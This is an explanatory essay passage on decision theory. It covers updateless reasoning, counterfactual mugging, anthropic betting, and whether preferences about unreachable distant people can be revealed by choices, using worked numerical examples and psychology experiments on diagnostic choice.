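An updateless agent still values branches it knows did not happen, but this usually does not affect what it does. Suppose Ines runs a relief depot with one large pump. A storm will flood either the north town or the south town, with equal probability, and a phone call will tell her which. The pump saves 10 houses in the north town if it floods, 6 in the south town if it floods, and none in a dry town. The best policy is to send the pump to whichever town floods, which saves ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8 houses on average.

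When the caller says "north", Ines still gives half her weight to the branch where the south flooded. But the number of houses saved in that branch depends on what she would have done on hearing "south". The branch adds 3 to the value of every policy that sends the pump south when the caller says "south", whatever the policy has her do on hearing "north". So it cancels when she compares policies that differ only in their response to "north", just as the bare far preference g cancels under CDT.

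More generally, let P(w) be the prior probability of branch *w*, and π(x) the act that her policy prescribes on observing *x*. Suppose that the worth of each branch depends only on the act she takes in it, and that she values the whole collection by adding up the branches, each weighted by its prior probability. Grouping the branches by what she observes in them gives

EU(π) = Σₓ P(x) · [ Σ_w P(w | x) · U_w(π(x)) ]

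Each observation has its own term, and the only act in that term is the one she takes on that observation. She therefore maximizes the total by maximizing each term separately. The part in square brackets is the ordinary expected utility of an agent who has updated on *x*, so the updateless choice and the ordinary choice are the same. Her preferences about the branches she has ruled out then do not affect her choices.

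Dai gives an example in which this happens without any explicit updating. A program draws balls one at a time from an urn with five red and five white, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red. The agent's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the color that came up. Suppose the first ball is red. The agent never sees that history in the orderings where the first ball is white, so its answer has no effect in them. The second ball is red in four ninths of the other orderings, so the agent gets the best average score by answering 4/9, which is also the probability given by Bayes's rule.

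The branches can't be evaluated separately when a predictor is involved, because the value of one branch then depends on an act in another. In the counterfactual mugging, Ines never acts in the heads branch, and her winnings there depend entirely on what she would do on tails. The same dependence can arise between two observations if a copy of Ines sees something different from what she sees.

Ines's values can also make her choice in one branch depend on what happens in the other. Dai says that a prior and a utility function for single programs are enough to represent an agent's preferences only if its preferences about one program are independent of what happens in another. His general formula also allows for agents whose preferences are not independent in this way. Suppose Ines dislikes inequality between branches, and subtracts from her average the gap between the numbers of houses saved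 in each. Sending the large pump wherever the flood is would save 10 houses in the north or 6 in the south, and score 8 − 4 = 4. If she also has a small pump that would save 7 houses in the north, using it there and the large one in the south would score 6.5 − 1 = 5.5. On hearing "north", she would therefore let three more houses flood to bring the result closer to what would have happened in the south. This is an interaction like h, but between branches. The independence axiom of standard expected utility theory rules out such a preference, and few people would want to defend it.

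### Two rooms and a coupon

The split is also of little help when one branch contains several agents who make the same observation, because it is unclear what each agent should believe about where she is. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong 2017, revised from a 2011 version) applies updateless reasoning to these cases.

A machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one agent in a room, and on tails it creates two identical agents in separate, identical rooms. Each agent can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. This is the Sleeping Beauty problem with rooms in place of days, so halfers would give tails a probability of ½ and thirders ⅔. Armstrong instead uses only the probability of the coin toss, the fact that identical agents choose alike, and what the agents value.

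Let *x* be the price. If the agents value the total for all copies, a policy of buying is worth

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − (3/2)x

so they should buy at any price below ⅔ of a pound. If they value the average, it is worth

½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x

and they should buy only below ½. At a price of 60 pence, the first kind of agent gains 10 pence on average by buying, and the second kind expects to lose 10 pence. They agree about every fact, including the coin. They differ in how they value what happens to a copy in another room, whom neither can affect.

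An agent who updates as a thirder and also counts both copies' winnings would count the second copy twice, once in her probability of tails and again in the stakes. She would value buying at ⅔ × 2(1 − x) − ⅓ × x, and so would pay up to 80 pence. But calculated before the toss, a policy of buying at 70 pence loses the copies 5 pence in total on average.

The average also depends on who else is in the population. If the agents care about Ω other people as well, the highest price they should pay is

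(2 + 2Ω) / (4 + 3Ω)

This is ½ with no one else, about 0.65 with ten others, and close to ⅔ with a thousand, which is another instance of the convergence that Tarsney and Thomas proved for large background populations.

Selfishness is harder to define than altruism. Suppose the two possible agents are Snow White and Beauty, and on heads each is equally likely to be the one created. Beauty might care only about the person with her own body. The heads branch in which only Snow White exists is then worth nothing to her, so buying at price x is worth ¼ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x), and she pays up to ⅔. Alternatively, she might count whichever psychologically identical person exists on heads as herself, but care only about herself on tails. She then pays up to ½. An agent who pays up to ⅔ therefore doesn't necessarily care about her copies.

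Armstrong applies the same approach to Nick Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher puzzle. Physicists consider two theories equally likely, but the second implies a trillion trillion times as many observers. A philosopher who reasons as a thirder takes his own existence as near-conclusive evidence for the second theory, and he offers to bet on it at a trillion trillion to one. Suppose the first theory implies one such philosopher and the second a trillion trillion. Armstrong concludes that the philosopher should bet at even odds if he is selfish in the second of the two senses. If he values the total for everyone, he should accept the enormous odds, because all the other philosophers will bet as he does and also win if the second theory is true. His bet then reflects concern for a great many people rather than extreme confidence in the theory.

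Apparent fear can have a similar source. Suppose X and Y are independent events, each with probability ½. If X happens, humanity survives and there will be 100 people in all; otherwise there will be 10. An average utilitarian can choose a coupon that pays £1 if X happens or one that pays £1 if Y happens. A pound raises the average by 0.01 among 100 people and by 0.1 among 10. The X coupon is therefore worth ½ × 0.01 = 0.005 to her, and the Y coupon ½ × (½ × 0.01 + ½ × 0.1) = 0.0275. She prefers the Y coupon, as though she thought survival unlikely, even though she gives X and Y the same probability.

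### Being updateless about one's own values

Dai's formula takes the utility function as given. But an agent also learns what its values are, and they might have been different. Treutlein argued in 2018 that a completely updateless agent would choose without updating on which values it turned out to have. If so, someone who accepts UDT should also accept the kind of cooperation that ECL recommends.

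Suppose a coin toss determines whether a workshop builds an agent who values welfare or one who values beauty. As in Treutlein's two-type example, the agent can compromise, which produces 2 units each of welfare and beauty, or serve only its own values, which produces 3 units of what it values and none of the other. Suppose also that each agent would care about both branches and give each a weight of ½. If both would compromise, there are 2 units of welfare in either branch, so the policy is worth 2 to the welfare agent. If both would serve only their own values, there are 3 units of welfare in one branch and none in the other, so the policy is worth 1.5. The figures for the beauty agent are the same, so compromise is better by both agents' values when judged from before the toss.

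After the toss, the welfare agent gives up a unit of welfare for the sake of an agent that nobody built. If it could set a policy for both agents using only its own values, it would have the other agent serve welfare too, but an agent that values beauty would have no reason to follow that policy. So the argument works only from a standpoint that gives some weight to both sets of values.

It also requires preferences about what happens in other branches, which discussions of UDT call *nosy* preferences. If each agent cared only about its own branch, it would get 3 units of what it wants by serving its own values and only 2 by compromising, and it would gain nothing from the other agent's compromise.

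Many people would not want to be updateless in this way. Suppose Ines is unsure whether the welfare of cows matters, and a year of reading philosophy convinces her that it does. If she thinks of this as learning which of two worlds she is in, and has no nosy preferences, she can act on what she has learned. If she is updateless about her values and they are nosy, she may have to keep making concessions to the view she has rejected. This would be a bad trait in an AI system meant to learn what people value, since it might keep serving values after finding out that nobody holds them.

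An agent with a fixed utility function avoids this, though it is unclear why such an agent should treat evidence about its values differently from other evidence. Treutlein took the argument to show that it is not obvious how updateless one should want to be, not to refute UDT. One might instead choose from the standpoint of an earlier self, using the wishes she had then about how her values should develop, which would make UDT partly a theory of what to value.

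### Prior probability as a degree of caring

After the coin lands tails, Ines is certain that it did, but if she is updateless, she still gives heads a weight of ½. That weight can't be her present belief about which branch is actual. In 2009, Dai described several ways to understand such weights. One is that only one possible world is real, and probabilities are beliefs about which one it is. Another is that all possible worlds are real, and the probability of each is how much the agent cares about it. He observed that caring more about some worlds than others seems arbitrary, but that arbitrariness may be less troubling in a value than in a belief.

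The mathematics is the same on both readings, because a branch enters the sum only as P(w) × U_w, its weight multiplied by its worth. If Ines doubled the weight of heads relative to tails and halved the worth of every dollar she would get on heads, the $10,000 would still count for 100 times as much as the $100, and she would make the same choice in every problem. The more general form of Dai's theory has no separate probabilities over worlds, only a utility function over the whole collection of worlds. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he suggests that the collection should by default include every mathematical structure, since Max Tegmark may be right that they all exist.

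*Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) describes the mugging as a decision that affects two universes of equal weight, one heads and one tails. On this account, Ines gets more in total by paying, and learning that she is in the tails universe changes neither weight.

On this reading, paying is a matter of what she values. If *h* and *t* are the weights she gives to the two branches, she pays when

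10,000h > 100t

so she pays if she cares about the heads branch more than a hundredth as much as about the actual one. If her sister cares only about what actually happens, *h* is zero and she refuses. Neither has made a mistake about the coin. To update on tails in the usual way is then to stop caring about heads, much as if her utility function had changed overnight. Martín Soto, a researcher on decision theory, explains the instability of ordinary agents in these terms.

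Someone can accept the calculation without believing that the other possible worlds exist. Possible worlds may be only a tool that agents use to do well in the real one. If so, agents who spend resources to benefit other possible worlds will tend to lose out to agents who don't.

### Paying for a world that is not actual

The most direct objection to UDT is that Ines knows which branch she is in. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, she can see $1,000 in box A and $1,000,000 in box B. The predictor filled B only if he foresaw that she would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing B full. Under UDT she leaves the $1,000, because a policy of taking it would probably have left B empty. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz holds that she should take both boxes, since that is guaranteed to get her $1,000 more. Like causalists about the original problem, he denies that one-boxers'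 larger winnings make their choice rational.

Readers of Nesov's post replied by considering the case where the coin lands heads. The predictor tells Ines that it landed heads and that he would have given her $10,000 had he not foreseen that she would refuse to pay on tails. She would then wish she were the kind of person who pays. Heads and tails were equally likely, so she should want to be that kind of person, and that kind of person pays when the coin lands tails.

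One of them also suggested a more familiar case. A contest sells 100 tickets at $100 each for a prize of $10,000, and by the time the seller reaches Ines's street, only two remain, one of which must win. She is out, so her friend Bob buys one for her. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Another reader thought that she owes it to him because the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others replied that she has a friendship with Bob to protect and may want him to do the same again, reasons that would not apply to a stranger she will never see again. Bob might also have given her the prize even if she were someone who would not have repaid him for a losing ticket. The case shows that people sometimes honor bargains they never made, but not that they would do so without reasons such as friendship or the hope of future favors.

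*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) drops the claim that paying follows from decision theory. It keeps the same recommendations but bases them on a separate consideration, something like cooperating with one's past self. A critic can then agree that she would lose by paying and discuss whether she has reason to keep to a plan she would have made. This makes the recommendation easier to accept, but it requires an explanation of why a promise she never made should bind her.

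The argument from what an agent would have chosen in advance also supports less than full UDT. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* considers a predictor who tosses a coin and offers $10 on tails, or $1,000 on heads if the agent would not have taken the $10. Declining the $10 is worth $500 on average and taking it is worth $5, so an agent who expected such an offer would rewrite itself to decline. But an agent that already knows how a coin landed expects to gain nothing from a rewrite that makes it give up money for the sake of the other result. It would therefore become updateless only for decisions from the time of the rewrite onward, and its prior would be its beliefs at that time, not those it had before observing anything.

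In a symmetric version of the mugging, the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then hands over $10,000 if Ines would also have paid on the other result. If she pays either way, she is certain to end up with $9,900, and if she refuses either way, she is certain to end up with nothing. An agent who ignores the branch that did not happen gets nothing, which counts against ignoring it. But Ines might pay without being updateless, because if she follows EDT, paying on heads can be evidence that she would have paid on tails. The symmetric version therefore supports considering what she would do in other circumstances more than it supports giving up money in Nesov's original case.

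### The choice of prior

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where the ½ in Nesov's sum comes from. If the coin is deterministic, it was always going to land tails, and the ½ describes what someone knew at some earlier time. A physicist who had measured the toss in midair would never have wanted to pay. An updateless agent therefore has to decide whose state of knowledge, and from what time, should determine her choice.

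Nothing she observes later can correct a bad choice. One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* proposed a second predictor, "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the first one. Suppose that Ines's prior gives a probability of *p* to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting the first predictor. Then

paying: (1 − p) × $4,950

refusing: p × $10,000

so she should pay only if *p* is below about 0.33. She cannot dismiss No-mega once the first predictor has appeared, because what she does now also determines what she would have received if No-mega had come instead. Another reader replied that a predictor who rewards payers is about as likely as one who rewards refusers, so that the two cancel. That may be sensible, but it too is a claim about the prior, and meeting the first predictor is no help in checking it.

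*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes a predictor who comes back the next week with the same request, based on the same toss. Judged from the prior, the calculation has not changed, so an updateless agent pays again. If he returned every week for a year, she would have paid $5,200, and the matching $520,000 would exist only in the branch that did not happen. Some people who were willing to pay once will want to stop long before then. Some defenders of UDT treat the branches as parties to a bargain, and on that view the agent in the tails branch might object to terms under which she always pays.

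An *open-minded* agent would revise her prior when she discovers a possibility she had overlooked, then follow the policy that looks best from the revised prior. She would not update on ordinary observations such as the result of the toss. It is hard to distinguish revising a prior from updating on an observation. If noticing that the coin was bound to land tails counts as revising her prior, she will refuse again.

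The same difficulty is sharper when the outcome depends on a mathematical fact. Suppose the predictor uses a remote digit of π instead of a coin and asks Ines for $100 if the digit is odd. If her prior does not include the digit, she gives odd and even a probability of ½ each, and she pays. She does so for the benefit of a branch that is impossible, not merely one that did not happen. If her prior contains enough mathematics to determine that the digit is odd, it gives even a probability of zero, and she refuses. Choosing from complete ignorance would not help, because she needs some mathematics to work out which policy is best.

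The argument from advance choice is attractive partly because an agent that follows it would supposedly never want to change how it decides. A comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* points out that there is no known proof of this for UDT. Such a proof, called a "tiling" theorem, would show that a UDT agent would choose to stay as it is or to build successors that decide the same way.

### Other agents and the word "I"

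Soto argued in 2024 that updatelessness involves a trade-off and is not a general solution to problems between agents. An agent that ignores some of what it observes is harder to exploit, but it also loses the use of that information. Suppose two agents can each claim 3 or 7 of 10 units, and both get nothing if their claims add up to more than 10. Alice thinks that 80% of other agents would notice a firm policy and settle for 3. Under her prior, the expected value of always claiming 7 is 0.8 × 7 = 5.6. If her policy were to give way to firm agents, most others would be firm with her and she would get about 3, so she chooses to always claim 7. If Ben has the same prior, they both claim 7 and get nothing. Each could see that the other would not give way, and an agent that updated on this would have claimed 3.

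Dai wrote in 2023 that he was no longer sure UDT was on the right track. He thought its main lesson might be that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realized. One of his examples concerns *indexical* values, which depend on who or where the agent is, such as wanting a chocolate for oneself. Before a machine copies Ines, she may want the two copies to share a box of chocolates equally, but afterward each copy wants the whole box. UDT seems to remove this conflict, but only because its utility function applies to complete histories of the world, in which nothing marks one of the copies as "me". People seem to have indexical values, and Dai did not know how an updateless theory should handle them. He also asked where an agent's preferences about copies come from, if they are to replace the probabilities that halfers and thirders disagree about.

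In another of his puzzles, two followers of UDT and one follower of CDT are paired at random, without knowing who is who, to play the prisoner's dilemma that Ines played against her copy. Each follower of UDT has an even chance of meeting the other. If both cooperate, each expects ½ × $1,000,000 = $500,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. So they cooperate, and the follower of CDT, who always meets a cooperator, defects and gets $1,001,000. The followers of UDT have chosen the best policy open to them, since neither can defect without the other doing the same, but they expect only about half as much as the agent who ignores such links.

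## What choices reveal about preferences over distant outcomes

An observer who sees only Ines's choices may be unable to tell whether she cares about distant people, even if that concern affects what she chooses. Suppose he offers her many chances to do 2 units of good nearby at a personal loss, and finds that she accepts whenever she would lose less than 102 units and refuses whenever she would lose more. The rule for correlated agents could explain this high threshold. If she follows EDT, values good equally wherever it happens, and thinks that 1,000 distant agents face the same choice with a correlation strength ρ of 0.05, she will accept a loss of up to 2 × (1 + 1,000 × 0.05) = 102 units. But other agents, including some who don't care about distant people, would have the same threshold.

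### One price, many explanations

Let *k* be the weight Ines gives to a unit of good done for people near her, compared with a unit of cost to herself. Let λ be the weight she gives to distant good compared with near good. If she ignores what acting costs the distant agents, the most she will pay for *d* units of good is

k · d · (1 + λNρ)

Her price tells the observer that k(1 + λNρ) is 51. It does not tell him how the 51 breaks down. All of these agents would stop at 102:

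| | k | λ | N | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidentialist with equal concern for everyone** | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.05 |
| **Evidentialist who cares half as much about distant people** | 1 | ½ | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| **Evidentialist who cares half as much about everyone else, near or far** | ½ | 1 | 1,000 | 0.101 |
| **Follower of FDT with exact copies** | 1 | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| **Causalist** | 51 | any | any | any |

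More offers of the same kind would not distinguish these agents, because each would give up as many as 51 units per unit of good, whether the offer is for one unit or a hundred. The offers also would not show whether the causalist cares deeply about distant people or not at all.

The evidentialist in the first row would pay only 2 if she lost her far preference, so the preference does affect her behavior. But that comparison holds her beliefs, near values and decision theory fixed, and the observer knows none of them.

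He does learn a little about how she regards the distant agents' costs. If she gives those costs a weight *w* relative to her own, and *k* and λ are both 1, the most she will pay is

d(1 + Nρ) / (1 + wNρ)

which is always less than d/w when *w* is below 1. So if correlation explains why she pays 102 for 2 units of good, *w* must be below about 0.02. Even then he cannot tell a *w* of zero from a *w* of 0.01, because an agent with the latter and a ρ of about 0.102 would also stop at 102.

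### Changing what she believes about the distant agents

The observer can learn more by changing what Ines believes about the distant agents and offering her the choice again. The table shows the highest price that three of the agents would pay under various changes.

| | Equal concern, ρ = 0.05 | Half concern for distant people, ρ = 0.1 | Causalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No change** | 102 | 102 | 102 |
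| **There are 2,000 distant agents** | 202 | 202 | 102 |
| **The distant agents are less similar, which halves ρ** | 52 | 52 | 102 |
| **The distant agents' acts do no good** | 2 | 2 | 102 |
| **Her own act does no good nearby** | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| **The only distant agents are 50 exact copies of her** | 102 | 52 | 102 |

Most of these changes distinguish the causalist from the evidentialists. Only the exact copies distinguish the two evidentialists from each other, because without them, the price depends on λ and ρ only through their product.

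Changing the reported number of agents works only if Ines believes the report and thinks the additional agents are as similar to her as the rest. A causalist like Tomas, the average utilitarian, might also respond if the report changed his estimate of how many distant people exist. The observer should therefore change how many distant people face Ines's choice while keeping the total number of distant people fixed.

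Changing how similar the agents are to Ines requires measuring ρ. An observer can usually measure someone's beliefs by offering her bets, but nobody can settle a bet about what agents beyond the horizon do. Exact copies avoid this problem by fixing ρ at 1, provided that Ines believes they exist and has not already worked out what she will do. They may also help to identify her decision theory. If the observer supplements the 50 copies with a thousand agents who share only her temperament, a follower of EDT who has not yet examined her motives will pay more, and a follower of FDT will not.

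He can compare her preferences about different distant outcomes by changing what the distant acts achieve. Suppose she pays up to 102 if the distant agents would relieve pain, but only 32 if they would make beautiful things instead. Her own act does 2 units of good in both cases, so the distant outcomes account for 100 of the first price and 30 of the second. She therefore values the distant beauty three tenths as much as the distant relief, whatever λ, N and ρ are, as long as they are the same in both cases. They might differ, because she may think that agents who make beautiful things reason less like her. He also can't learn from the ratio how much she values either outcome compared with anything nearby.

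A causalist should pay nothing for an act that has no nearby effects, so such an act seems to be the cleanest test. However, a causalist who enjoys thinking that distant people are doing well might pay for that pleasant thought, which is a nearby effect. To rule this out, the observer could arrange for her to forget the whole episode as soon as she has chosen. Someone buying comfort would then stop paying, while an evidentialist who cares about the distant people would still pay up to 100.

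### Preferences between options nobody can offer

If Ines and her sister both followed CDT, none of these tests would distinguish them. Whether Ines would then have a preference about distant people depends on what a preference is.

The philosopher John Broome came to a similar question from a debate about Hume. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he considers the view that no preference is irrational on its own. A moderate Humean adds that some preferences are irrational together, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Broome tests this view in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods* with the example of Maurice, which is reconstructed in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018). Maurice would rather stay home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten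 him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay home, because he thinks turning down the mountains and staying home would be cowardly.

Maurice can avoid circular preferences by counting "home when the alternative was Rome" and "home when the alternative was mountaineering" as different outcomes. He then ranks the first at the top and the second at the bottom, with Rome and mountaineering between them. But anyone with circular preferences can distinguish outcomes this way, and if every such distinction is acceptable, the rule against circular preferences excludes nothing.

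To give the rule content, we have to ask how Maurice ranks staying home when the alternative is Rome against staying home when the alternative is mountaineering. Nobody could offer him that choice, because the first option exists only when the other option is Rome, and the second only when it is mountaineering. Broome calls a preference *practical* if someone could face a choice between its two options, and *nonpractical* if no one could. He argues that a moderate Humean has to accept that rationality does not constrain practical preferences at all, unless she admits that some preferences, including nonpractical ones, are irrational in themselves.

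Under CDT, Ines's preference about distant people resembles a nonpractical one because she can never choose between two worlds that differ only beyond her horizon. But the obstacle is physical, and someone who lived beyond that horizon could make such a choice. Maurice's obstacle comes from how the options are described, so no change of location would remove it.

The philosopher James Dreier used nonpractical preferences in 1996 to defend the moderate view. He proposed that Maurice imagine a choice between mountaineering and a way of staying home that is not cowardly. If Maurice prefers to stay home, his preferences are not really circular. In reply, Mamou imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for different reasons. She chooses mountaineering over staying home because she loves skiing, Rome over mountaineering because she loves the city, and home over Rome because she would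 get homesick. Her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's, but nothing suggests that she would pass Dreier's test. So two people can make the same practical choices but have different nonpractical preferences, much as two agents can both stop at 102 but care about distant people to different degrees.

Filipović (2024) argues in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* that Dreier's test is too easy to pass. Herb, an investor, prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of Fiat whenever Volkswagen is the alternative. He can add whatever nonpractical preferences the test requires and still make choices that follow the same cycle. The same worry applies to Ines under CDT, since she can claim any preference about distant people and none of her choices will conflict with it.

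### Ranking items of news

The theory that Richard Jeffrey developed in the 1960s, which became the basis of EDT, does require such claims to be consistent with each other. Buchak explains in *Decision Theory* that Jeffrey's agent ranks propositions, which Jeffrey suggested treating as items of news. "Distant people flourish" is such an item, and so is "Ines gives to the clinic". The value of an item is the average value of the ways it could be true, each weighted by its probability given that item. An act is an item of news that the agent can make true by choosing it. Ines can therefore rank good news about distant people above bad news even if she can't influence which she would receive.

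Suppose an agent says that it would be good to learn that distant people flourish and bad to learn that they suffer. Learning only that they either flourish or suffer must then rank between the two. If she also said that she would rather learn this than learn that they flourish, at least one of her claims would be wrong. The need for consistency therefore limits what she can say, though she could be consistent and still be insincere.

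Even a complete and honest ranking of the news would leave some of the observer's problem unsolved. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved what a ranking must be like to fit Jeffrey's theory, but Buchak notes that his theorem determines probabilities and values less precisely than some other such theorems do. Suppose distant people either thrive, get by, or suffer, and compare two ways of filling in an agent's beliefs and values:

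| | Probability, Ines | Value, Ines | Probability, Clara | Value, Clara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **They thrive** | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| **They get by** | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **They suffer** | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |

Clara is more optimistic than Ines, but she minds distant suffering much more. They still rank all news about these people in the same order. For example, both are indifferent between learning that distant people get by and learning that they either thrive or suffer. For Ines, the second item is worth the average of 1 and −1, which is 0. For Clara, thriving is three times as likely as suffering but one third as good as suffering is bad, so the average is also 0. An agent's probabilities and values can be replaced in this way, without changing her preferences, whenever there is an upper or lower limit to how good or bad things can be for her.

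The observer could tell the agents apart by asking how likely each thinks distant suffering is. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, starts from how probable an agent finds various propositions under a supposition and what she prefers under that supposition. Her preferences and her judgments about which propositions are more likely can together determine her probabilities and values uniquely.

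His theorem can underpin both causal and evidential theory. In another chapter of the same book, *A General Theory of Conditional Beliefs*, Joyce suggests that the two theories need not disagree about value, since "all value is news value". They disagree about the standpoint from which an agent should evaluate her acts. An evidentialist supposes that she has learned that she will give to the library, while a causalist supposes that she brings it about. Ines can therefore rank distant flourishing above distant suffering under either theory, but only evidential supposition connects that ranking to her acts.

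But Joyce takes preferences as given. Someone who thinks a preference must be able to affect a choice will deny that the causalist Ines had this preference.

### Can a preference exist without affecting any choice?

A practical reason to define preferences by choices is that anyone can observe a choice. If the two sisters would choose alike from every set of options, it may also seem empty to say that only one of them cares about distant people.

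Buchak distinguishes several views of utility. On some views, preferences define an agent's utility function, which may be just a convenient summary of them. On others, utility is a psychological quantity, such as strength of desire, which preferences only help us discover. Someone who defines utility by preference, and preference by choice, has to conclude that the two causalist sisters have the same values. Someone who thinks of utility as strength of desire can say that their values differ. Functionalists hold that desires are real but are defined at least partly by their role in preference. They could take either side, depending on whether they count a desire's role in hopes and disappointments as well as in choices.

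Standard decision theory already relies on preferences that people's choices could rarely reveal. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, which derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences, uses *constant acts*, which have the same outcome whatever the world is like, such as a dry picnic whether or not it rains. As Filipović points out, people can rarely choose such an act. Anyone who accepts only preferences that an available choice could reveal therefore has trouble with Savage's theory as well as with preferences about distant galaxies.

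Emotions and sincere statements could also distinguish the sisters. If both value honesty and a friend asks whether they care about distant people, Ines will say yes and her sister will say no. Ines might also pay to avoid a film about distant suffering because it would keep her awake. These differences are consistent with the cancellation under CDT, which applies when a far preference matters only by setting the worth of distant outcomes. Here the preference also affects two nearby things, whether an answer is true and how well Ines sleeps.

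Most people who care about distant places would leave traces like these, so a defender of the choice-based view can often accept that they have the preference. The two sides disagree about an agent who never speaks of distant people and feels nothing about them, because only hypothetical choices could be the basis for such an agent's preference.

Suppose someone offered Ines a device that could reach people beyond the horizon. She would pay to help them and her sister would not, even if both followed CDT. But a cousin who cares about everyone she can affect and nobody else would also pay, because the device would bring those people into her near region. Hypothetical choices therefore cannot distinguish Ines from her cousin. Their actual choices can distinguish them if they follow EDT, because with the original 1,000 correlated agents Ines would pay up to 102 units and her cousin only 2.

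### Experiments on acting for the news

Psychologists have tested whether people choose acts that are signs of good outcomes but do not cause them. *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (Quattrone and Tversky, 1984) describes an experiment in which 38 students held a forearm in circulating cold water before and after exercising. According to *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), the students believed they were helping with research on athletics. Between the two trials, some heard that people with healthy hearts can bear the cold longer after exercise, and others heard the opposite. On the second trial, the students tended to endure the cold for longer or shorter, whichever they had been told indicated a healthy heart. Most denied that they had tried to do this, and those who denied it were more likely to conclude that their hearts were healthy.

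The experiment has the structure of the smoking lesion problem, since each student's heart type is already fixed. The tickle defense applies here too, because a student who notices that he is holding on for the sake of good news also learns that his endurance is little evidence about his heart. His endurance seems to remain good news only while he overlooks his reason for it. Ines knows her reason for cooperating with her copy, so the experiment is weak evidence that people would act as she does. Some students may also have wanted the comfort of feeling healthy, which the act itself causes, and others may have felt the cold differently because they expected to.

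Quattrone and Tversky's second experiment, about voting, was closer to Ines's problem. They described an election between two parties and asked students whether they would vote. Some students read that the turnout of each party's supporters would decide the result, and others read that voters without a party would decide it. One more vote had the same effect in both versions, but only in the first was a student's decision evidence about what the deciding voters would do. Students who read the first version were more likely to say they would vote.

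An evidentialist would show the same pattern, but so would a student who mistakenly thought that his voting would induce others to vote. Quattrone and Tversky call the effect the "voter's illusion". The students also had nothing to lose by saying they would vote. In real elections, people may vote along with their fellow supporters out of loyalty or a sense of fairness.

In four later experiments, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010, *Self-deception requires vagueness*) asked people to track a dot as fast as they could after telling them that speed was a sign of either high or low intelligence. Participants shifted their speed in the flattering direction only when feedback on their performance was vague. Sloman and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between observing an act and intervening to produce it. On their account, vague feedback lets people treat a deliberate change of speed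 as something they merely observed about themselves, which is harder when they know exactly how much their speed has changed.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, propose that one mental process selects an act and another draws conclusions from it as if someone else had acted. In their experiment, financial incentives led people to deceive themselves when sorting items into categories, and the amount of self-deception varied with the incentives. On this model, the first process may select an act because it would be good news, even if the person doesn't endorse EDT.

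These experiments test *diagnostic choice*, or choosing an act because of what it indicates. They don't test concern for unreachable places, since the participants wanted good news about their own hearts or abilities, or about an election. The same is true of the study of Newcomb's problem that MacAskill and colleagues ran with other researchers.

An experimenter could test both together without mentioning other galaxies, because the past is also in the far region. Suppose 1,000 people decided last week whether to pay for a donation to strangers. They sealed their answers in envelopes, and a computer has already sent the money. Today's participant faces the same decision without knowing how they chose. The experimenter could vary the number of envelopes, how similar the earlier participants are to her, and what the donations achieved, and see whether the most she will pay changes.

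Unlike Ines's observer, this experimenter could also measure the participant's beliefs about correlation. Before she decides whether to pay, he could offer her small bets on the contents of a random envelope, with some bets counting only if she pays and others only if she does not. He could then open the envelope to settle the bets that count. If her price rose with both the correlation and the good that last week's donations did, she would probably care about people she could no longer affect. She might still care only about people on Earth and not about anyone beyond the horizon.
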